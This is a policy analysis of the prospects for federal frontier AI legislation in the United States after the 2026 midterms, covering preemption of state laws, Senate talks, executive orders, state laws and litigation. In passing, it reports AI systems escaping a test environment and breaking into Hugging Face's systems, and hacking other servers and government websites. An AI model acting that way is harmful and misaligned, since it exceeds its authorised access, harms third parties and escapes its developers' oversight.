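| The White House expects courts to strike down the state laws anyway, so a federal override is worth only 2 | 4 | 2 | None |
| The bill overrides fewer state laws, which is worth 5 to the industry and costs Democrats 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 to 5 |

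The last row describes the House sponsors' June draft, which would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said these included a California law on disclosing training data. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

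The July bill would bar states from regulating developers on only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws such as those against fraud. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was only partly satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the override of state laws and notes that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

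Sponsors also made a concession to the other side by giving the July override no expiry date, whereas the June one would have ended after three years. The July override would also bar states from imposing these rules on any AI developer, including companies too small for the federal law to cover.

The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but a state could argue in court that an obligation already in force is not new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A judge might give the summary some weight but would not be bound by it.

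### How the Senate talks stalled

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar tried to make a similar trade in September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) traces their talks largely to a resignation at Anthropic, at a time when cyber incidents had raised fears that developers were losing control of their models. On September 10 the senators seemed close to agreement, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill as early as the next week.

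A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. One disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who checks compliance can decide whether a law has any effect, because a duty to prevent catastrophic risks would mean little if the company alone judged whether it had complied.

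Hawley and Blumenthal meanwhile pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election. Their article appeared hours before the companies signed the White House accord, so the signing did not cause the stall, although senators who knew it was coming may have felt less need to hurry.

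The talks are still evidence of what Republicans might accept. The Senate's Republican leader and the chair of its Commerce Committee were considering giving the federal government the power to block AI models, which goes far beyond the White House's March framework. But they were considering it in private, which commits them to very little, and the negotiators had not settled how strong the power would be.

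### The people a deal would need

Cruz's position on AI regulation has shifted considerably. In September 2025 he proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers apply for waivers from federal regulations (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*). A year later he was negotiating a duty of care. He may now worry more about the technology, or he may be willing to accept safeguards in order to replace what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws. Although he loses his committee chair in January, his support would make it easier for other Republicans to vote yes, and Democrats need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster.

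Trahan and Obernolte agree that one federal law should govern how companies develop frontier models. Obernolte stresses a clear national framework that promotes innovation, while Trahan puts more weight on accountability and worker protection. Both were open to changing their draft. Trahan told reporters in June that she would not have started "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026). She will now be in the majority, where she can press her own leaders for a vote but will face more pressure from Democrats who oppose any override.

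Democratic leaders have been more willing to wait. Ted Lieu, a member of the House leadership who was helping write the party's own AI framework, argued in the spring that Democrats would get a better deal after the midterms. In the Senate, Schumer held private forums on AI in 2023 and published a roadmap in 2024 that left the drafting to committees. If he leaves it to them again, the committee chairs will largely decide what the Senate considers.

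The White House wants the override but has resisted much of what Democrats want in return. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. Trump's order that month created only voluntary reviews of new models. He may object less to a law that requires what the companies already do, especially since the accord he signed with company leaders raised the possibility of writing its steps into law.

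The industry is divided over the override. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national standard (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In 2025, Amodei criticised a ten-year override as "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and safety plans (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, he proposed mainly a federal floor, under which companies that complied could still be sued.

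Amodei's position helps Democrats argue that a frontier company can accept both safeguards and state laws, which makes a strong law easier to defend in public. But it gives Trump little reason to sign one, because a federal floor would still leave companies facing different rules in different states.

### The argument that divided government yields no law

The argument starts from the premise that a Trump veto would hold. With 260 House seats, Democrats would need 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override it, and few members break with a president of their own party on an issue their voters rarely rank first. This premise is strong, although a disaster could weaken it.

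It then assumes that Trump will reject the safeguards Democrats want. His record supports this for licensing and other strict controls, but the assumption is much less certain for disclosure and audits, since he has already praised companies for promising audits.

The next premise is that Democrats won't override state laws in return for weak safeguards. Advocacy groups would punish them for doing so. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Public Knowledge's change of mind shows that some of this opposition depends on the terms, but the groups that reject any override will be harder to win over.

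The last premise, and probably the most important, is that both sides can tolerate having no law. Trump can point to the accord, and Democrats can rely on state laws while they wait for the 2028 election. Waiting also worked for Democrats recently, when they held out until the midterms and won. If both sides can tolerate the status quo, each may hold out for better terms, so they can fail to agree even when a compromise would leave both better off.

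### The argument that divided government yields a deal

Supporters of this view point out that a president can challenge state laws in court or put pressure on states, but an executive order does not by itself displace a valid state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If judges agree, a company that wants one national rule will need Congress to pass a statute. Democrats also need a statute to bind every frontier developer in the country.

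The argument also requires a bill that both parties can accept. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the FRONTIER Act. This shows some agreement between the parties, but six members are a small sample of the House, and they chose to work together because they already wanted a bill. The bill remained in committee, so the other members never had to take a position on it.

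More state laws don't necessarily make agreement on a federal law more likely. Illinois joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers in 2026, and every new state law makes a national standard more attractive to companies. But it also gives Democrats more to lose from an override. In the model above, if the override became worth 9 to the industry and a loss of 7 for Democrats, there would still be a deal, but only for a stricter law than before.

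The last premise is that party leaders will make time for the bill. Two earlier bills that offered safeguards in exchange for overriding state law show how important this is.

In 2016 a Republican Congress passed, and President Barack Obama signed, a law strengthening federal power over toxic chemicals. Chemical companies accepted stricter federal reviews partly because states were writing their own rules, and the law limited what states could do about chemicals that federal regulators had reviewed. The first bipartisan version had been introduced three years earlier.

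In 2022, a bill that would have created national data privacy rights and overridden many state laws cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it did not protect consumers as well as the law in California, her home state. Her objection was enough to keep the bill from a House vote, even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency.

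These two cases can't establish a base rate, but they help an analyst decide what to look for. The 2016 case and the privacy bill both had a bipartisan committee vote, and the 2016 case also had the companies' support. If Jeffries or Schumer endorsed an override, that would therefore be a better sign that a law could pass than another bipartisan press conference.

A deal can happen only if all its premises hold, and a single refusal can prevent it. Congress will therefore probably pass no law unless the consequences of waiting change. Smith (2026) takes a similar view in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, arguing that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

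### The bull and bear cases of March 2026

When the White House released its framework, a political analysis on Lieu's website set out a bear case, in which Congress would pass nothing in 2026, and a bull case, in which it might pass AI legislation. Events since then have tested most of the premises behind the two cases.

| Case | Premise in March | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
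| Bear | Gridlock between the parties would continue | Congress had passed no frontier AI law |
| Bear | Democrats wanted to add subjects such as labour, privacy and civil rights | The House sponsors released a broad draft, then introduced a narrower bill |
| Bear | Child safety and creators' rights had held up Congress for years | Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety |
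| Bear | Democrats might wait for more power after the midterms | They won both chambers |
| Bull | The White House was serious about a law | Trump adopted a voluntary review programme and a voluntary accord |
| Bull | Lawmakers had until August, and then the defense bill | The FRONTIER Act did not leave committee, and the Senate talks stalled |
| Bull | Fear of more state laws would make Republicans offer concessions | Senate Republicans discussed a duty of care and a power to block models |

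The bear case was right about the outcome but less accurate about one of the reasons, which was that talks would become harder as Democrats added subjects. By September the Senate negotiators had instead concentrated on catastrophic risk, and they still could not agree. A narrower bill removes some disputes, but not the one over how much power the government should have.

The bull case was right that Republicans would make concessions, although they made them late. It also identified the election as a deadline that gave Republicans a reason to deal while they still controlled both chambers. That deadline has passed. Republicans can still offer Trump's signature and some Senate votes, but they can no longer offer to put a bill on the schedule.

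In March, the premise that Democrats would wait meant waiting for an election eight months away. Waiting now means leaving frontier AI without a federal law until at least January 2029, with no guarantee that Democrats will win the presidency. That makes delay harder to accept for Democrats who think the danger is urgent, but not for those who trust the states to regulate AI.

The analysis called failure likely but put no probability on either case, so nobody can score its judgment of the odds. It was still useful because its premises were specific enough to check. An analyst could turn each premise into an event in a tree, such as whether a Senate committee would vote on a frontier AI bill before August.

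### A standalone bill

Sponsors would introduce this kind of bill in January 2027 and take it through the ordinary committees. Only this route has enough room for the whole bargain, including audit rules, a new office and the boundary between federal and state law. A revised FRONTIER Act would be the natural starting point because its sponsors have already negotiated over the wording.

If the bill fails, the most likely reason is that Democratic leaders deny it floor time. If it overrides state laws, they will hear the objections that stopped the privacy bill in 2022, many of them again from California. If it doesn't, they will expect a presidential veto and may prefer to spend the time on something else. Leaders can also block a bill without voting against it, so refusing carries little political risk.

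A Senate committee vote with several Republicans in favour would be stronger evidence that a federal AI law will pass than a House vote alone. With 260 seats, Democrats could pass a strict bill in the House to show voters what they stand for, knowing that it would fail in the Senate.

### The defense bill

Congress can also put AI provisions in its annual defense bill. In November 2025, Republicans tried to revive their override of state AI laws and considered adding it to the defense bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress left the override out of the final bill.

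That failure suggests a limit on what can pass by this route. The negotiators who settle the final text want the bill to pass, so they have reason to drop any provision that could lose votes or that another committee claims jurisdiction over. They are the people most likely to block an AI law on this route, and a full override of state laws gives them an obvious reason to do so.

A narrower provision on security would fit much better. Warner's bill builds on the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency and would amend an intelligence law that Congress enacted as part of the defense bill for 2025. Negotiators could take just the requirement to give that center access to new models. That requirement would leave state laws alone, so Democrats would have little reason to object, and Republicans could describe it as a defense against foreign hackers.

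The president has less power over the defense bill than over most others. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days. Members of both parties voted to override because they wanted the defense bill itself, so the vote gives no reason to expect that Congress would override a veto of a standalone AI law.

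### A narrow law after an incident

An accident or attack could lead Congress to pass a short bill on one danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. *The Framework Podcast* (2026) reported that members introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act within days. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act also cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

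More than four months later, neither bill had become law. The incident led members to write and negotiate bills but did not create enough political pressure to pass them. It apparently killed nobody, and most voters did not experience its effects directly. A larger incident could have a different result, so the July 2026 incident is better evidence about minor incidents than about disasters.

The main advantage of a narrow bill is speed, and the quickest way through the Senate is unanimous consent. The most likely obstacle is therefore a single senator's objection. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that a Republican's objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill, while two of his bills on other subjects passed. After an objection, the majority leader would need days of floor time and 60 votes to pass the bill,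 and public attention might have moved on by then.

An incident can also rescue a broad bill that is already close to passing. In 2002 Republicans held the presidency and the House, and Democrats held the Senate. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill to regulate the auditors of public companies. A week later the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in July, and President George W. Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, later that month. A frontier AI bill that cleared committee in 2027 might likewise have poor prospects until an accident or a fraud gave party leaders a reason to take it up.

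## Action without Congress by the White House, the states and the courts

The president, the states and the courts can each bind AI companies without a new act of Congress, so a scenario in which Congress does not act is not necessarily one of self-policing. As an invented example, suppose an analyst gives a federal frontier AI law a 15% chance by January 2029. If Congress passes no such law, the analyst sees a 10% chance of a binding federal order, a 60% chance of a new state law and a 5% chance of a court judgment that restricts developers. If these three events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 34%. The chance of no new binding rule is then 0.85 × 0.34, or 29%, compared with an 85% chance that Congress passes no law. In reality, the events would affect one another.

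### Powers a president can use alone

A president who ordered the licensing of AI models under an old statute would probably lose in court, because under the "major questions" doctrine judges expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic importance. A licensing requirement could also violate the First Amendment. If judges treated models or their outputs as speech, officials would have to set clear standards, decide quickly and justify each refusal to a court. Presidents therefore rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes.

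| Power | What a president can do with it | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set conditions for the AI that agencies buy, or stop buying from a company | Conditions must relate to purchasing, and officials can't use contracts to punish speech |
| Export controls | Restrict foreigners' access to models, chips and technical data | They don't cover Americans' use at home, and most published information is exempt |
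| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and demand information from companies | The action must serve national defense, and most of the powers expire unless Congress renews them |
| Testing agreements | Examine a model before release | The company must consent |

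The Trump administration used procurement against Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the Pentagon's actions were unconstitutional. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute. In *Top Gov't Contracting Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026*, Law360 expected federal courts to decide later in the year whether the administration had overstepped.

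If the designation stands, any developer that depends on federal contracts will find it hard to refuse an official request, even one with no legal force. If it is overturned, companies can bargain more freely. So although the case began as a dispute over military use, it is useful evidence about executive power.

In June 2026, the US government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. A ban on foreign users can also affect Americans, because a company that can't check each customer's nationality may have to block everyone.

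The president's emergency powers look weaker than they did a year ago. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the main emergency statute does not allow a president to impose tariffs, which suggests judges will read the law's other vague phrases narrowly. In 1952 the court rejected a broader claim of power when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

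Biden used the Defense Production Act in his 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs, and the requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. In February 2026 Pentagon officials threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its model without the company's limits on military use. A demand for information fits the act's wording fairly well, but an order to change a model or withhold it from sale would be much harder to defend.

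### The voluntary testing framework

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary federal reviews of "covered frontier models". Developers can have the government benchmark a model and can give officials confidential access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The order specifies that it does not create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit requirement.

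The framework that puts the order into practice is not public. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the White House says it finalised the framework on August 1 but has described it only in general terms, without disclosing its contents, the participating companies or the legal basis. Allen's organisation, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, requested this information in August and sued four federal offices for it on September 1. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

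Critics doubt that companies can refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Allen goes further, saying that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That claim can't be checked because the terms are unpublished. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit.

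The best evidence for the critics came before the framework was finished. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured OpenAI to limit access. Without a statute or published rule, officials had thus influenced who could use a new model. But OpenAI agreed to the limit, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused.

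The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes are hard to place in the outcome classes described earlier, which count stopping a model as blocking power. Officials temporarily kept Fable 5 from foreigners and GPT-5.6 from most customers, but neither episode gave them a standing power to keep a model off the American market. Classing the country as having state co-regulation in December 2026 is reasonable only if temporary and partial restrictions don't count as blocking power. A forecaster should write that into the resolution criteria, since a similar episode in late 2028 could otherwise settle the question in a way the forecaster didn't intend.

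The administration can also enforce laws that already apply to everyone. In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as also being the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The task force could prosecute fraud or hacking that involves AI, but it can't write safety standards.

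### Three state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

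New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow SB 53 closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as part of a push for a national framework led by the states, and quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

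About a fifth of Americans live in these three states, but the laws also affect people elsewhere because developers sell the same models everywhere. If Illinois requires an audit of how a developer tests its models, people in Texas use an audited model too. Where deadlines differ, it is easiest for a developer to meet the shortest one, so New York's 72-hour deadline could become its standard practice everywhere.

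Rules on how people use AI spread less easily from state to state, because a company can often turn off a feature in one state and leave it on in the rest. Doing so takes some engineering, and the company will make some mistakes about where users are. A new state law on testing or audits therefore deserves more weight in a scenario analysis than one on a particular use, such as making fake sexual images.

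States can also retreat. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it in 2025 after objections from industry, and repealed it in 2026. Companies will find it harder to complain about a patchwork if the states' frontier AI laws become more similar, but only three states have such laws so far.

### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump's order against state AI laws relies mainly on lawsuits and money. It required the attorney general to create a litigation task force, which the Department of Justice established in a January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins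 xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) points out that the order also brought back limits on federal funding for states with AI laws, similar to ones that Congress had considered but not enacted. The lack of a statute is a legal weakness, because the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending and an agency can attach a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. The law firm DWT (2025) considered states "certain to challenge" any concrete steps.

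An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises can do that. The Justice Department therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* calls this "preemption by lawsuit, not by decree". Until a judge agrees, companies have to obey the state law.

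The order's exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI apply to the federal legislation that Trump wants, not to the lawsuits. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, notes that the exceptions were absent from the first draft, which had met opposition from both parties.

### The legal arguments over state laws

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause. Courts almost always strike down a state law that openly favours local companies. If a law treats everyone alike, the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church* requires a challenger to show that its burden on interstate commerce is clearly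 excessive compared with its local benefits.

The federal argument is that frontier models are national products, and a developer can't build a separate one for each state. So California in effect regulates how a company in Texas develops a model for customers in Florida. Each new state law adds reports, deadlines and auditors, and the combined burden could be much larger than that of any single law.

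States can reply that SB 53 applies equally to every large developer, and that most of those companies are based in California. A state has little protectionist motive to burden its own leading industry. States can also cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The court rejected the argument that a state law's effects in other states should almost automatically invalidate it. Publishing a safety plan also costs an AI company far less, relative to its revenue, than rebuilding barns costs a pig farmer. The states have the better argument on disclosure, but their argument would weaken if several of them demanded incompatible safety tests.

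The Justice Department's memo refers to state laws "preempted by existing Federal regulations", but Congress has passed no frontier AI law for state law to conflict with. A voluntary review doesn't create a conflict either, since a company can let federal officials test a model and still send California a report. A conflict with the federal framework would also be hard to prove because the government won't publish it.

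Federal lawyers might do better with a national security argument. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because the law interfered with the president's foreign policy, even though Congress had not overridden it by statute. But that policy included agreements the president had signed with foreign governments. An international agreement on frontier AI would give Trump a much stronger argument than his domestic order does.

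If judges struck down a state law under the dormant commerce clause, Congress could reverse the result by authorising states to pass such laws. A ruling based on the First Amendment would be much harder to undo.

### Suits and rulings so far

The Justice Department entered its first major case in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's discrimination law. The law exempted AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued in part that this exemption authorised unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. That argument has no obvious use against SB 53, which doesn't tell companies how to treat different groups.

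Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Legislators then repealed the law. When the administration issued a proposal in July against state AI laws that it considered ideological, the Colorado rules it singled out were already gone, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The administration got much of what it wanted without a court judgment, although industry pressure on the law had started well before the lawsuit.

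Minnesota kept its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic images of a person's intimate parts. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted too much speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused an emergency order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day.

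That was a defeat for xAI and the administration, but it reveals little about whether the ban is constitutional. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm. Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case tested a state law on frontier safety, so neither should change the odds for SB 53 much.

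Appeals are also slow. State of AI, an annual review of the industry, predicted that within twelve months Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed the order within two months, but the prediction about the Court was still unresolved in mid-2026, and the review conceded that "litigation clocks are unkind to twelve-month predictions". The Supreme Court could decide a case on a frontier law before January 2029, but a scenario tree should include a branch in which the case is still on appeal then.

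### Florida's request to restrain OpenAI

State officials can also use general laws against a particular company. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its consumer protection law, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, the state's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an order that would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

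Uthmeier made the request in the circuit court for Highlands County, according to *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (WLRN, 2026). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) lists the grounds, including incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into other organisations' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Uthmeier's broader claim was that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out the same day. Either side could use it, because it suggests both that the company's technology was hard to control and that its own controls had worked.

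The part about minors is easier to grant because it concerns a product people use in Florida, and a judge can tell whether the company has complied. To restrict development, the judge would have to connect a consumer protection law to research OpenAI does mostly in California, then decide what counts as an adequate guardrail. For a temporary order, the state would also normally have to show that it will probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair.

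If a judge granted the whole request, one state court would have blocking power over one of the world's leading developers, at least until an appeal. That outcome belongs in the catch-all branch. The request also shows that pressure for intervention doesn't come only from Democratic states.

Four nonprofits went further in November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development, citing the danger of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*). In federal court, plaintiffs must show a specific and imminent injury, and judges often reject suits over a risk that everyone shares. A state attorney general enforcing the state's own law has less trouble meeting this requirement, so Florida's request matters more for a forecast.

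### Liability in place of regulation

Ordinary damages suits can also change what companies do. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Learned Hand, an American appeals judge. Under it, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $20 million test would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The test would prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × $5 billion, or $25 million, so the company should run it.

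A jury applies this standard after the harm, so nobody has to write a technical rule in advance. Lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots show how quickly companies can respond. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Later that year the company stopped open-ended chats for users under 18, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after parents in California sued over their son's death. Public criticism and the prospect of new laws probably also contributed to these changes.

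Liability is a weaker substitute when the harm has many possible causes. A family suing over a chatbot may have the chat logs, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. State frontier AI laws can help by creating evidence. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation of SB 53, but a private plaintiff could still cite a company's published safety framework and argue that the company ignored its own standard of care.

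Litigation has produced national rules after Congress failed to act. In 1997 tobacco companies and state attorneys general agreed on a settlement that needed federal legislation, but the bill failed in the Senate in June 1998. That November the companies settled directly with 46 states, agreeing to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising. The states had decades of medical evidence and very large healthcare costs. They don't yet have comparable evidence or costs from frontier AI, so a settlement on that scale by January 2029 is unlikely without a disaster.

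Judges may not welcome this role. At a bar association discussion in California, the new chief judge of the federal court that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this", according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

### How the routes affect a deal in Congress

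New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress meets, so the industry will begin 2027 subject to more state requirements. How much it will concede in exchange for a federal override of state laws depends on whether it expects those laws to survive in court.

The bargaining model used earlier for Congress can include the chance that judges strike down the state laws. In that model, an override of those laws was worth 6 points to Trump and the industry and −4 to Democrats. Both values are zero if judges are going to strike the laws down anyway, so each should be multiplied by that side's estimate of the chance that the laws survive.

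| What the two sides expect | Least strictness Democrats accept | Most strictness Trump and the industry accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are sure the state laws will survive | 4 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Both see a 50% chance of survival | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Democrats see an 80% chance, Trump and the industry 30% | 3.2 | 1.8 | None |
| The Supreme Court has struck the laws down | 0 | 0 | None for a law with real safeguards |

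In the third row, each side expects to win in court and so sees no reason to make concessions. A clear appeals court ruling upholding SB 53 would move both sides towards the first row and make a federal law more likely and stricter. A final ruling against the states would take away the Democrats' main leverage, and federal policy would probably stay voluntary unless Trump wanted safeguards for other reasons.

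Pressure from the White House could also make companies want a law. A developer that has to negotiate each release with officials under unpublished terms may prefer a statute with written standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Large damages awards would have a similar effect, since only Congress can shield companies from lawsuits nationwide. But a liability shield would be one more concession that Democrats would have to justify, and the advocacy groups that oppose overriding state laws would probably oppose it too.

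## How political and procedural signals change the odds

Congress, the White House, the states and the courts produce AI news almost every day, and most of it should barely change a forecast about federal law. To decide how much an event should change the forecast, an analyst needs a starting probability and a measure of how informative the event is.

### How often bills become law

A sensible starting point for estimating a bill's odds is the base rate, the share of past bills that became law. First Branch Forecast's *Do 218 Co-Sponsors Make a Difference?* (2018) found that 3.5% of the 108,086 bills introduced in Congress between 1999 and 2016 became law. The share fell below 2% in the 2023–2024 Congress, which passed 274 of the more than 16,000 bills introduced. That was the fewest laws in modern history, according to Legis1, a congressional news service.

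The current Congress had enacted 101 laws by its 534th day, in June 2026. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists 34 new public laws and 5,069 new bills from January to August 2026. Dividing the laws by the bills would understate the share of bills that become law, because Congress passes many of its laws in its last few months.

A bill's chances improve sharply once it leaves committee. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) followed bills through three Congresses and also searched larger laws, such as the annual defense bill, for language that began as a separate bill.

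| Stage the bill had reached | Congress | Became law on its own | Became law inside another bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, past committee | 2017–2018 | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| Senate bill, past committee | 2019–2020 | 21% | 10% | 31% |
| Senate bill, past committee | 2021–2022 | 29% | 18% | 47% |
| House bill, passed by the House | 2017–2018 | 28% | 7% | 35% |
| House bill, passed by the House | 2019–2020 | 28% | 8% | 36% |
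| House bill, passed by the House | 2021–2022 | 28% | 12% | 40% |

Passage by the Senate is a better sign that a bill will become law than passage by the House. In the three Congresses, about 55%, 46% and 64% of Senate bills that passed the Senate became law on their own. House bills that passed the House became law much less often, because the Senate took no action on more than half of them.

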